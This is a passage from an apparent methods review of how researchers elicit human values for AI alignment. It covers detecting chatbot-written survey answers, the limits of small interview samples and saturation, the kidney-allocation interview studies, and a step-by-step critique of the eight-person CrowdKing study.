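When copy and paste were blocked on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell from 84% to at least 27.5%, but there was a worse side effect, as 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. Xu and Malkin suspect that blocking would work better elsewhere, but for now they recommend allowing pasting and recording it. Participants should know that what they type is being logged. The log also needs careful reading, because people copy and paste for many reasons. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, and many may have been looking up a word or moving their own text.

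Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is easy, but people with a reputation to lose rarely answer honestly. None of the 150 Prolific participants admitted using it, including the five whose behaviour looked suspicious. Open questions with no right answer worked better. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist. Only one of the other 153 participants did, and that group more often named a relative or a friend.

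Automatic text detectors are weakest against AI agents that imitate a particular person throughout a survey, where they would be most needed. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) measured how often a detector gives an AI text a higher score than a human one, where guessing would give 0.5. The best detector for each survey reached 0.81 to 0.93 on answers AI had written from scratch, and 0.64 to 0.74 on human answers AI had polished. For the imitating agents, the best averaged 0.61. Looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers, such as suspiciously even lengths, raised this to 0.75.

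Even the improved method is not accurate enough to act on. It catches 28% of agents when set to wrongly flag 5% of humans. Among 1,000 respondents, ten of them agents, it would catch about three agents and wrongly flag about 50 humans. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data but that no single method does so reliably. A few workers account for most chatbot use. Without the 21 heaviest users, the rate in Sehgal and colleagues' data would have fallen from 1.0% to 0.4%. They therefore recommend that platforms combine warning signs across many studies.

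### Pay and rejected work

Workers' pay varies widely across these studies. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour and Xu and Malkin $15, while the annotators who built Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90, depending on their country and education. Those annotators were also trained, and people audited their written explanations. Sulik plausibly argues that low pay and boring tasks encourage people to rush. But Sehgal and colleagues found more chatbot use in better-paid studies, even after allowing for study length, perhaps because those studies are harder or involve more writing. Raising pay without changing the task may therefore not bring more genuine answers.

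Researchers almost never withhold pay for cheating, although the threat of losing it is supposed to discourage workers from doing so. They approved 99.6% of the submissions in which Sehgal and colleagues found chatbot help, about the same rate as for other submissions. They also approved all 60 such submissions that came from studies explicitly banning AI and had received a payment decision.

Rejection can still influence what honest people write, because it affects their future work as well as the fee. Xu and Malkin, like many researchers, admitted only workers with an approval rate above 98%. Under that rule, a worker who has completed 100 tasks is still eligible after one rejection but not after two. She therefore has good reason to write something long, correct and inoffensive instead of "I just felt sorry for him", and chatbots are very good at producing such text. The pressure is presumably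 greatest on people who find it hard to write in English. If researchers then exclude everyone whose prose looks too polished, they will lose some of the people that country and ethnicity quotas were meant to include.

Researchers studying values can avoid much of this by paying participants whether or not their answers are used in the analysis. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, even those whose answers they suspected. Researchers can also say in the instructions that short and clumsy reasons are welcome, and publish the results with and without the suspect answers, along with the age, country and first language of the people they left out.

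## What a small qualitative sample can establish

A researcher who distrusts a thousand hurried answers can instead interview twenty people for most of an hour each. People thinking aloud in a live conversation can't easily paste in a chatbot's reply, and the interviewer can ask about any answer that is unclear. Whether such a small sample is enough depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

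### Four kinds of claim

Suppose an interviewee choosing between two kidney patients says she cares whether a patient has dependents, but not how many. Researchers might use interviews like hers to support four claims.

| Claim | Example | Support from a handful of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| A way of reasoning exists | Some people treat having dependents as a yes-or-no matter | Strong, even from one convincing case |
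| How it works | They do so because they think losing a parent is terrible however many children suffer it | Fairly good, if the accounts are detailed and fit people's choices |
| How common it is | Half of Americans do so | Very weak |
| What causes it | Becoming a parent makes people do so | Very weak, though interviews may suggest the idea |

One case can refute a claim about everyone. For example, a single person who reasons differently is enough to refute a modeller's assumption that each extra dependent always strengthens a patient's case by the same amount. But an interview only records how she explains her reasoning, and her explanation may be wrong. People in the choice-blindness experiments sincerely defended choices they had never made, so it takes further evidence to show that someone's account of her reasoning is true.

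Interviews are most useful for learning how a person reasons. An interviewer can find out what the person looks at first, what she ignores and what would change her mind. The interviewer can also change the scenario to see whether the person follows her own rule. A researcher may learn more from five such accounts than from 500 one-line justifications.

Causes are much harder to establish, because the researcher has to know what would have happened otherwise. Six of ten parents in a sample might treat dependents as a yes-or-no matter, compared with three of ten non-parents. If parenthood made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear 37% of the time. A larger sample would make such a gap less likely to arise by chance, but the cause could still be another difference between parents and non-parents, such as age. An interviewee who says she favours patients with children because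 she has children herself may be right, but she has never made the choice as a childless person.

### The arithmetic of small numbers

Interviews can reveal a view only if somebody in the sample holds it. If a share p of the population holds the view and the researcher picks n people at random, the chance of meeting at least one holder is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share holding the view | Chance with 8 interviews | Chance with 20 | Interviews needed for a 95% chance |
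|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 25% | 90% | 99.7% | 11 |
| 10% | 57% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 34% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 8% | 18% | 299 |

A few interviews will almost certainly turn up any common view, but they often miss a less common one. Researchers usually want to find many views, which is harder than finding one. If ten unrelated views are each held by 10% of people, twenty interviews will miss at least one of them about 73% of the time. Researchers can also record only the views that people mention. If only half of those who hold a 10% view bring it up, each interview has a 5% chance of revealing it, and the chance of hearing it in twenty interviews falls from 88% to 64%.

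A view's absence from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the view is rare. If none of eight people holds it, the exact 95% interval for its share of the population runs from 0% to 37%. An exact interval contains every share for which the observed result would not be too unlikely. If 37% of people held the view, eight randomly chosen people would all lack it about 2.5% of the time, which is the usual cut-off. If none of twenty people holds it, the upper limit is still 17%.

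All these figures assume random sampling, which interview studies of values don't use. If the people who hold a view never volunteer for interviews, no number of interviews will find it. A researcher can also do better than the formula predicts by choosing whom to interview. If she wants to learn what dialysis patients think about waiting lists, the first patient she interviews will probably tell her something that twenty random Americans would not.

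For reasons like these, Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, advise against using such formulas to plan interviews. They add that researchers rarely know how common a theme is before they start, and that the calculation may lend a study a "misleading veil of scientific authenticity". This is a fair objection to using a formula to choose 29 interviews. It does not justify reporting that 20% of interviewees did something and letting readers assume that about 20% of people do, because that inference needs random sampling even more than the formula does.

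### Twenty interviews about kidney patients

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty people to find out whether simple models can represent how people decide who should get a kidney. Several of the researchers had also worked on the studies of how stable such choices are.

The researchers recruited American participants on Prolific between January and July 2024 and paid each at least $20, with a bonus for interviews longer than 45 minutes. Thirteen participants were women and four were men. Thirteen were white and six were Black, and the oldest who gave an age was 53. On a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), participants averaged 2.31 on social issues and 3.15 on economic ones.

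The interviewer first explained kidney disease and dialysis, then asked participants to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new allocation rules. Participants said which facts about patients should and should not count, and the interviewer asked about any they had missed from a list of nine. They then thought aloud about three pairs of patients. For the first pair, a program set two features that the participant had just called relevant against each other. For example, one patient might have three dependents and one year on the waiting list, and the other no dependents and seven years. The other two pairs were the same for everyone, and Keswani and colleagues took them from the stability study by Boerstler and colleagues, where people had often wavered over them. Finally, participants rated how well five descriptions, such as going with one's gut or adding up priority weights,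 matched the way they had decided, and discussed whether AI could help with such decisions.

Two researchers coded the transcripts separately, labelling both what people said and what it implied about their reasoning. They discussed their differences, and the whole team then developed the labels into themes. This method, called reflexive thematic analysis, treats themes as the researchers' interpretations, so coders compare their readings to understand the text better rather than to reach a high agreement score.

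Ten of the twenty participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. A linear model gives each feature a fixed weight, so a second dependent must add as much to a patient's score as the first. One participant rejected this, saying that "the suffering is enormous in both situations", whether one child or two might lose a parent, so she saw dependents as more of a yes-or-no matter. Two others said that child dependents counted only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough that the children probably were too.

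Another participant compared years of life first and considered dependents only when the years were close. No set of fixed weights can describe this rule. Suppose a difference of up to four years counts as close. One dependent can then decide between patients who differ by four years, so a dependent must be worth more than four years. But when the difference is six years, the participant ignores dependents, even if the patient with fewer years has three of them, so each dependent must be worth less than two years.

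The interviews also showed that people can give weight to the same fact for different reasons. Some participants favoured the patients who had waited longest because those patients probably needed a kidney most urgently, some because they had suffered longest on dialysis, and some because it was fair to respect the queue. A survey would record the same weight on waiting time for all three groups. But if better dialysis made waiting safer and more comfortable, the first two groups would have less reason to care about waiting time, while the third group's reason would be unchanged.

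Asked which of five descriptions best fitted how they had decided, most participants chose adding up priority weights. This is limited support for a linear model, because they could say which features mattered more but couldn't give precise weights, and many confused how they had decided with how a hospital ought to decide. Someone can also think in terms of weights and still give no weight to a second dependent. Participants' remarks about particular patients are probably better evidence than their choice from a list of abstract strategies, and judging by those remarks, linear weights misdescribe how some people reason.

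The interviews are much poorer evidence of how many people reason this way.

| Finding | Participants | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Used thresholds or other non-linear rules | 10 of 20 | 27% to 73% |
| Voiced uncertainty about their judgements | 6 of 20 | 12% to 54% |
| Changed an opinion during the interview | 4 of 20 | 6% to 44% |

On these figures, the share of people who would change their minds could be anywhere from one in seventeen to nearly one in two. The intervals account only for chance, but the participants also leaned liberal. Two of the three pairs were known to be hard, so the researchers probably saw more uncertainty than easier pairs would have produced. The count of ten might be too low, because someone who never mentioned a threshold may still have used one.

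The interviewer's introduction may have created some of the thresholds. It told participants that patients survive five to ten years on dialysis on average, and they often used this figure to decide when waiting time began to matter. The interviews still show that threshold reasoning exists, but people who hadn't heard the introduction might have chosen a different threshold or given every year of waiting equal weight.

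The changes of mind raise a similar problem. Two participants changed their view of dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but later counted it as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients. Keswani and colleagues see these changes as learning, which is plausible, and the transcripts show what each person was considering at the time. But nobody judged the same patients without being interviewed, so the study can't show that the conversation caused the changes.

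### Checking what people said against what people chose

If people really use the rules they describe, those rules should help to predict their choices. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tested this with a model in two steps. A person first edits each feature, for example by ignoring it or by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some". She then compares the patients' edited features. For patients A and B,

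P(A over B) = σ( [h₁(A₁) − h₁(B₁)] + [h₂(A₂) − h₂(B₂)] + … )

where A₁ is patient A's value on the first feature, h₁ is the person's editing rule for that feature, and σ is the S-shaped function that also turns differences in score into probabilities in a reward model. If every rule simply multiplies the feature by a fixed weight, this is an ordinary linear model. If the rule for dependents gives 0 for none and 1 for any number, it is the yes-or-no rule from the interviews. Cousins and colleagues also let the rule for one feature depend on the value of another.

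For each person, they learned the rules from 70% of the choices and predicted the rest. The data came from 15 and 40 people in the two stability studies by Boerstler and colleagues. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed heuristics from the interviews.

| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
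| Two-step, with editing rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The editing rules clearly helped with the simulated decision-makers, which the researchers had built to use such rules, but made almost no difference with real people. Many interviewees had described their reasoning as if-then rules, yet decision trees, which consist entirely of such rules, did worse than linear weights.

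This doesn't refute what the interviewees said. A linear model can predict most choices correctly without matching how people make them, because a yes-or-no rule and a fixed weight rarely lead to different choices. If patients are equally likely to have no dependents, one or two, only two in nine pairs compare a patient with one dependent to a patient with two, and in many of those the other features will decide the choice. For one real participant, the two-step model learned from choices alone that the first dependent counted for much more than the second, and that years of life mattered mainly when a patient had no dependents. That resembles what people said in the interviews. But the model predicted 78% of this person's choices and the linear one 76%, a difference that could easily be noise. Cousins and colleagues also say that user studies have yet to test how well people understand and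 trust such models.

A developer who only needs to predict choices between ordinary patients can therefore keep using linear weights, as long as each person has their own set. The interviews matter more when the system has to handle unusual patients or explain its decisions. For example, a linear model trained on patients with up to two dependents would give a very large advantage to someone with six, and a person who uses the yes-or-no rule would find that absurd.

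### When to stop interviewing

Many qualitative researchers justify their sample size by saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) measured when this happened in their data. They had interviewed 60 women at high risk of HIV, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria, about how women discuss sex and how truthfully they report it to researchers. They analysed the transcripts in batches of six and noted when each code, or category, first appeared.

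The 30 Ghanaian interviews yielded 109 codes. Eighty had appeared after six interviews and 100, or 92%, after twelve. The Nigerian interviews added only five more, one of them new in substance. Common themes appeared earliest. Thirty-five of the 36 codes that applied to the most women overall had appeared within the first twelve interviews.

Later tests mostly agree. Hennink and Kaiser reviewed sixteen interview-based tests and found that, excluding a few outliers, saturation came after 9 to 17 interviews, with an average of 12 or 13. More ambitious aims required more interviews. One study needed 20 to 40 to find the overarching themes across four countries. Another needed up to 24 to understand everything its themes meant to people, although most of the themes had appeared within nine. *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) also recommends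 nine interviews for finding themes and 24 for understanding their meaning.

This evidence comes mainly from narrow studies of similar people, often patients with the same disease. Guest and colleagues asked every woman they interviewed the same questions in the same order, and warned against using their result to justify "quick and dirty" research on varied groups or vague topics. Americans of different religions and politics are likely to differ more in their views on who deserves a kidney than patients do in their views on an illness they share. Guest and colleagues suggest that a researcher comparing groups, such as liberals and conservatives, might interview twelve people from each. This would reveal the themes in each group but would not precisely measure the difference between them.

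The tests are also limited because they compare the codes found early in a study with those found by its end, so they can't show that a view is missing if no participant expressed it. Under random sampling, twelve interviews have a 97% chance of including someone who holds a view shared by a quarter of the population, but only a 46% chance for a view shared by 5%. So researchers can reach saturation after twelve interviews and still know little about minority views. Guest and colleagues point out that a person who doesn't mention something in an interview may still think it important.

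Braun and Clarke (2021), in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, reject saturation more fundamentally. They argue that it makes sense only if themes already exist in the transcripts. In reflexive thematic analysis, the method they developed, researchers create themes by interpreting what people said, and a further reading can always produce another interpretation. Researchers therefore have to judge when to stop collecting data, and they can't fully settle this in advance. Braun and Clarke also complain that researchers often use saturation as a "rhetorical device" to reassure reviewers. One study of videos, for instance, checked for saturation at the twelfth video because Guest and colleagues had supposedly shown that twelve was the minimum.

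Saturation does depend on the analyst. A researcher who uses five broad codes will stop finding new ones much sooner than one who uses five hundred, as Guest and colleagues also recognise. But whether anyone in the sample objected to counting dependents at all doesn't depend on interpretation in the same way. If no one did, even an excellent analysis of the transcripts won't show how such a person would argue, and a developer who relies on the study won't know to ask. Researchers who reject saturation as a test of completeness therefore still face the question of whom they have missed.

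Keswani and colleagues followed Braun and Clarke and stopped at twenty participants because they judged their data rich enough to show how people's reasoning differs from computer models'. This is a good reason to stop when the aim is to find out whether such differences exist, but the participants may still have left out important rules.

In *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies*, Malterud, Siersma and Guassora (2016) propose that researchers consider a sample's information power. The more relevant information the sample holds, the fewer people it needs. Information power depends on the study's aim, how closely the participants match that aim, the use of established theory, the quality of the conversation and the type of analysis.

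By these standards, twenty was a reasonable number for the kidney interviews. The question was narrow, psychologists had already described many of the rules that people might use, and the interviewer could follow up each answer. But the participants were members of the public who did not need any experience of kidney disease, and the researchers wanted to compare them, both of which call for more people. Twenty workers typing one sentence each would have far less information power, even with the same aim and the same patients. Information power gives no required number of participants and no point at which a study clearly fails, so researchers can judge their own samples generously. It does at least make them consider the quality of the interviews, unlike a rule such as "twelve is enough".

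### From twenty people to "human values"

Some researchers choose their few interviewees at random so that a small study's findings will generalize better. *How many cases do I need?* (Small, 2009) argues that random selection does not achieve this, and a simple calculation supports that claim. Even if Keswani and colleagues had drawn their twenty participants at random from all Americans and everyone had agreed to take part, finding ten who used non-linear rules would still have been compatible with anywhere from 27% to 73% of the population using them.

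Small recommends choosing cases for what they can contribute to an explanation. In sequential interviewing, one of his two alternatives, each person is a separate case, and the researcher uses what she learns from one to decide what to ask the next or whom to look for. If the first interviewee says it matters whether someone has dependents but not how many, because every child's loss is terrible, the researcher might next look for a father of five, who may think the number matters. In his other alternative, the extended case method, the researcher uses a case to test and improve an existing theory.

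On this approach, a finding generalises to other cases when its explanation applies to them. The explanation for the kidney rules is that people simplify when they have too many facts to weigh, and psychologists have observed this in many other kinds of decision. A related idea is transferability, the reasoned claim that a finding from one setting applies to another because the two are alike in relevant ways. *Which Cases Do I Need?* (2024), a review of qualitative methods, similarly distinguishes conceptual from empirical generalisability. Roughly, the first is whether an idea from one case helps explain others, and the second is whether what is true of the cases studied is also true of a wider population.

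Readers can test a claim of transferability by comparing the settings. In the kidney interviews, participants had to choose between two people described by the same six features, most of them numbers. A housing officer ranking applicants by income, family size and months on a waiting list has much the same task, so she may well use thresholds too. Someone comparing two chatbot replies has no table of numbers to simplify. She may ignore some of what she reads, but the interviews give little reason to expect her to use the same rules.

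The comparison can also give a reason not to transfer a finding. Keswani and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that nephrologists (kidney doctors) seem to put medical factors first and prefer to leave social ones to policymakers. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that its doctors would give dependents the weight that many of the interviewees did, although the doctors might use similar shortcuts with the medical facts.

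Claims about "human values" often blur the difference between what some people value and what most people value. For example, one interview can show that some people care about a patient's dependents, but that tells a developer very little. A developer could act on the finding that most people do, but interviews with twenty people in the United States cannot establish it. Keswani and colleagues write that human moral decision-making is "nuanced, non-linear, and dynamic". Their interviews support this as a description of how people can reason, but showing that people usually reason this way would need much broader evidence. They acknowledge that their participants were all in the United States and that moral values differ between cultures.

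*What Can You Do With a Single Case?* makes this criticism more sharply, arguing that the distinction between theoretical and empirical generalisation is untenable and hides the claims theoretically minded researchers make about the world beyond their cases. This seems true of many studies of AI and values. A researcher who says she is only developing a concept, but then recommends that companies change how they train their systems, is assuming that enough people fit the concept to make the change worthwhile. The distinction is still useful if she states that assumption, because other researchers can then check it.

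Based on their kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues recommend modeling each individual's reasoning, with more flexible rules than linear weights allow. The interviews give good support for modeling individuals, since even a few people who rank the same features differently show that one set of weights will misrepresent somebody. Whether the extra flexibility is worthwhile depends on how many people use non-linear rules and how often those rules change a choice. The results of Cousins and colleagues suggest that, for ordinary patients, such rules seldom change the choice.

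### Using interviews and surveys together

Researchers can use interviews to choose which features and answers to put in a survey, then use the survey to measure how common they are. The kidney interviews suggest several changes to a typical scenario. One is to include patients with one dependent, not just patients with none or two. A survey with only none or two cannot detect a rule based only on whether a patient has dependents, because every rule that favours dependents gives the same answer. For the same reason, the kidney weights could not have revealed a threshold, since they came from features with two levels each.

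Researchers could then show everyone two pairs of patients who differ only in their number of dependents, none against one and one against two, and let people flip a coin instead of choosing. Someone who follows the yes-or-no rule should choose the patient with a dependent in the first pair and flip the coin in the second. Someone who gives each dependent the same weight should choose the patient with more dependents both times, unless a difference of one seems too small to matter. A third pair, one against five, would help separate these possibilities. Repeating the pairs a week later would show how many people were following a rule and how many had wavered.

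The same survey could test what causes a threshold. The researchers could tell a random half of the participants how long patients survive on dialysis, and check whether more people in that half than in the other start counting waiting time at five years. They would need about 290 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%. Estimating a share of around 20% to within three percentage points would take a random sample of about 680 people, and online workers are not a random sample.

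Researchers can also use surveys to decide whom to interview and what to ask. Keswani and colleagues used the two pairs from the stability study to learn what people were thinking when they found a choice hard. Cousins and colleagues then built the rules from the interviews into a model and tested it on choices from the original studies. Researchers could next interview the survey participants whose choices the model predicts worst, since those people are the most likely to use a rule nobody has thought of.

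A survey whose answer options come from interviews will also leave out views that the interviews missed. Even with random sampling, twenty interviews have a 36% chance of missing a view that 5% of people hold. Among 680 survey participants, about 34 would hold that view, and if they had to pick from the listed answers, the researchers would count them as supporters of something else. An open box for other answers lets them object, but this only helps if someone reads the responses.

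## An eight-person study of stories and justifications, examined step by step

In *CrowdKing*, Petrov, Lu and Beekman (2025), three students at Delft University of Technology, tested whether stories and justifications reveal more about people's values than bare dilemmas do. They call the study, their final project in crowd computing, exploratory. Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, they think preferences capture too little to represent values, and they wanted a richer method that online workers could still complete quickly. It would be unfair to judge a student project with eight participants by the standards of a large experiment, but the paper prints every scenario, answer and written reason, so anyone can check each step between the answers and the conclusions.

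### The four conditions and the answers

Workers on Prolific answered one question in each of four conditions. The first condition used bare dilemmas. One dilemma begins "A community leader is distributing 100 portions of food between two groups", which have 40 and 20 people. Workers had to say whether a 70–30 or a 50–50 division is better.

The second condition used stories. One begins, "You are the sovereign of Dhair." The ruler has 700 tons of grain. Illness has left many city people unable to work, and they ask for 75% of the grain. The farmers warn that with less than 40% they may struggle to sow next year's crop, which could bring famine. The ruler can give the city its 75% or the farmers their 40%. The third and fourth conditions added a justification prompt, the third to a bare dilemma and the fourth to a story.

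Petrov and colleagues labelled one answer to each question "Proportional" and another "Equal". In the fourth condition, participants could also choose "Compromise". Nine people finished the study, and the researchers approved eight. A programming error invalidated two of the story answers.

| Participant | Bare | Story | Justification | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proportional | Equal | Equal | Compromise |
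| 2 | Proportional | lost | Equal | Equal |
| 3 | Proportional | Equal | Equal | Compromise |
| 4 | Proportional | lost | Equal | Compromise |
| 5 | Proportional | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| 6 | Proportional | Equal | Equal | Proportional |
| 7 | Equal | Equal | Equal | Proportional |
| 8 | Proportional | Proportional | Equal | Compromise |

One person chose Equal in the bare condition and five chose it with stories. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the stories helped participants empathise with the people affected, that writing reasons made them reflect, and that the two together produced the most balanced decisions. They describe these findings as preliminary and concede that differences between the scenarios may have influenced the answers.

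### What else changed between conditions

That concession matters more than the paper suggests. A confound is a second difference between conditions that could explain a result as well as the intended difference does, and this study had several. Each condition used three scenarios that appeared in no other condition.

| Condition | Subjects | Who decides | Question | Answers offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
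| Bare | Food, park repairs, disaster relief | A leader or government | Which is better? | 2 |
| Story | Grain, a well, horses | You, as sovereign | Which is fairer? | 2 |
| Justification | Grades, prize money, vaccines | A teacher or others | Which is fairer, and why? | 2 |
| Both | Herbs, water, flood repairs | You, as sovereign | Which is fairest? Explain. | 3 |

A participant who went from the bare condition to the story condition therefore read about a different problem, took on the role of a ruler and answered a question about fairness instead of one about which option was better. Any of these changes could have affected the answer. For example, someone might think it better to send most of the money where most people live, without having considered whether that is fair.

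Each participant saw only one of the three scenarios in each condition. In the story condition, all five Equal answers came from the grain story, and the only other valid answer was about a neighbouring kingdom's request for horses. The supposed effect of stories is therefore almost entirely the effect of one story. According to the appendix, seven of the eight participants got the grain story, counting the two whose answers were lost. If the software had chosen among the three stories at random, with equal chances, at least seven people would have got the same story less than 1% of the time.

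The order of the conditions also appears to have been the same for everyone. The paper mentions no randomisation, and one participant complained that the question "before the last" lacked the option they wanted, a complaint they had also made when justifying an answer about vaccines in the third condition. Participants filled in a questionnaire after each condition, and the version given to the last three participants asked whether the task had made them think about new perspectives. Those three therefore had some encouragement to reflect before anyone asked them to justify an answer.

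### What the label "Equal" covered

In the grain story, the Equal answer gives 60% to the city and 40% to the farmers. In the horse story, it means sending ten horses to a kingdom that has suffered a natural disaster, which is generous but has little to do with equality. In a story about two flooded towns, it means helping the poorer one, while using the treasury to partly assist both counts as Compromise. One participant chose Compromise in the story about medical herbs and explained, "I would try to negotiate a 50-50% split with them."

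The Proportional label is just as inconsistent. In the bare dilemma about disaster relief, one town has 1,000 residents and the other 500. The Proportional answer gives the larger town twice as much money, so each resident gets the same amount. Under the Equal answer, residents of the smaller town would each get twice as much as those of the larger one. Someone who cares only about treating people equally could sensibly choose Proportional here and Equal in another scenario, and the coding would record a change of principle.

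The grading question has the opposite problem. One student did more of the research and writing, while the other did more to prepare the presentation. All four participants who got this question gave the students equal grades and referred to the students' contributions. One participant wrote, "It is not like one did more than the other." Petrov and colleagues define the Proportional principle partly as "you get what you work for", and these participants were applying it to two students who, in their view, had earned the same grade.

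### Testing the switches

The sign test asks how often chance alone would produce switching as one-sided as the switching observed. It leaves out people who gave the same answer both times and treats each switch as a coin toss, because if the condition made no difference, switches towards Equal and away from it would be equally likely. If b people switch towards Equal and c switch away from it, then n = b + c, and

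p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

where m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. (When b and c are equal, p is 1.)

Six people gave valid answers in both the bare and the story conditions. Equal was chosen in one of eight answers in the bare condition and five of six in the story condition. These totals alone fit three patterns of switching between answers.

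| Switches to and from Equal | What the one person who first chose Equal did | p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | Chose Equal again | 0.125 |
| 5 to 0 | Gave one of the lost answers | 0.06 |
| 5 to 1 | Switched to Proportional | 0.22 |

The individual answers show a 4-to-0 split. Chance would produce a split that one-sided, in either direction, about one time in eight. Because participant 7 had already chosen Equal, this comparison could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 even if all five others had switched.

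Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a less cautious version of this test because the exact test often misses real differences in small samples. Their version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value, which gives 0.06 for a split of 4 to 0. They checked its error rates only for samples of ten pairs or more, so it may be less reliable with six.

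The comparison between the bare and justification conditions gives much stronger evidence that people's answers differed, with seven people switching to Equal and none switching away (p = 0.016). However, the two conditions used different questions. In one set people divided food and public money, and in the other they mostly graded students or allocated vaccines. They might have answered just as differently if nobody had asked them for reasons. Repeating the study with 800 people would make p tiny, but it still wouldn't show whether the questions or the request for reasons caused the difference.

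Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that when a single example represents each condition, an experiment's functional sample size is one, however many people take part. They illustrate this with studies of whether jurors believe child witnesses, some of which found children less credible than adults, some more credible, and others no different. Most had used one child and one adult reading the same script. When Wells and two colleagues used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied much more within each age group than between them. The earlier studies had mainly compared a particular child with a particular adult. In the same way, the grain story can't represent stories in general. *CrowdKing* used three scenarios per condition, but with so few participants, one scenario supplied nearly all the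 story answers.

### Whether the remarks show empathy or reflection

Participants' comments might still support the empathy explanation, even if the counts do not. One participant said that seeing the perspectives of both city and farm people "really makes you think", which fits the researchers' reading fairly well. Other comments on the grain story suggest different reasoning. One person would feel sorry for "them" but would not risk "our own livelihood". Another thought that far more people would suffer if the city got its wish, a judgement about numbers much like those people made in the bare condition. A third favoured farmers because "I'm from a little village too", which might be called empathy, but only for one side.

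Participant 7's comment fits the empathy explanation worst. The participant said that the question had kept their feelings out of the decision because there was a bigger picture to consider. Petrov and colleagues quote this as an example of the reflection that justifications produce, but in the appendix the participant is commenting on the story condition and mentions the 40% of the grain. So by this participant's account, the story made feelings matter less.

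Other research gives reason to doubt that a story simply adds empathy. In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024) gave 334 French psychology students three dilemmas about killing one person to save five, either with a short story or as questions alone. The story did not affect how acceptable the students found the sacrifice or what emotions they reported, but it made them more likely to say they would carry it out, partly because the act seemed more plausible. In *What we say and what we do*, adding realistic context to a hypothetical choice made people more willing to harm someone else for their own gain.

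The evidence that justifications caused reflection is no better. In the experiments by Ng and colleagues, thinking about reasons changed roughly one answer in 48, so it is hard to believe that a similar request changed seven out of eight here. The third and fourth conditions also contradict the simple account that stories make people favour equality. Both asked for justifications, but only the fourth had stories, and Equal answers fell from eight in the third to two in the fourth. If stories increased support for equality in the second condition, they seem to have had the opposite effect in the fourth. Stories might conceivably work differently when people must explain themselves, but the new scenarios and the extra Compromise option could account for the fall on their own.

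That extra option also weakens the claim that the combination produced the most balanced decisions. Four people chose Compromise, which wasn't available in the other three conditions, and the rest split evenly between Equal and Proportional. One participant may have been answering as a fictional king rather than expressing a view about fairness. After keeping the herbs for their own citizens, they added that if the neighbouring village protested, "we could invade them with our healthy troops". Another explained that "my obligations are first with my kingdom", which is a good reason for a ruler but may not be much evidence of what this person thinks is fair between strangers.

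### What the written reasons and the pilot revealed

The justifications are the most useful part of the study because they show that people who choose the same option can want different things. Three people divided the vaccines evenly between elderly patients and essential workers. One thought neither group could go without. Another would have given more to the workers but noted that this "is not an option", since the only uneven division on offer favoured the elderly. The third also seems to have leaned towards the workers. A rubric or reward model built from the three choices alone would treat them as three votes for equal shares, although probably only one of these people wanted that.

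Participants wanted other answers that weren't listed. One would have split the park budget 600–400, and another would have sent five horses instead of ten. Participant 6 asked for more options "even if some may seem to make no sense". Eight people were enough to expose several gaps in the lists of answers.

A written reason can also be too unclear to use. Participant 7 chose to help the port town and wrote, "Riverstone won't be able to repair itself with time. However, Riverstone will." The participant presumably meant to contrast the two towns, but we can't tell which one they thought could recover alone. If it was the port, the reason contradicts the recorded choice.

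Opinions on having to write were mixed. One participant found the questions without a text box more rushed, while another rated the justification condition "boring". Of the five people who rated how engaging each condition was, two rated the story higher than the bare dilemma and three rated them equally.

The practical faults would have been serious in a larger study. The researchers expected the task to take five minutes, but it took ten to fifteen. A server problem stopped nine of the ten workers in the first trial from finishing. At least three scenario numbers in the appendix don't match what the participant wrote about. For example, the appendix lists participant 4's last answer under the flooded towns, but the participant mentioned an outbreak in the justification. These mismatches don't change the counts of Equal and Proportional answers, but they would spoil any analysis that compared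 scenarios.

### A design that could separate stories from justifications

To learn what stories do, researchers have to give people the same dilemma with and without a story. They can test justifications at the same time by using every dilemma in four versions: with a story, with a justification, with both, and with neither.

| | No justification | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare text** | Dilemma 1, 2, 3 … | Dilemma 1, 2, 3 … |
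| **Story** | Dilemma 1, 2, 3 … | Dilemma 1, 2, 3 … |

This is called a crossed design. The effect of stories is then

average over dilemmas of [share choosing an answer with the story − share choosing it without]

and the effect of justifications is the same calculation with and without the prompt. Subtracting the story effect among people who don't justify their answers from the effect among those who do shows whether the combination does anything special.

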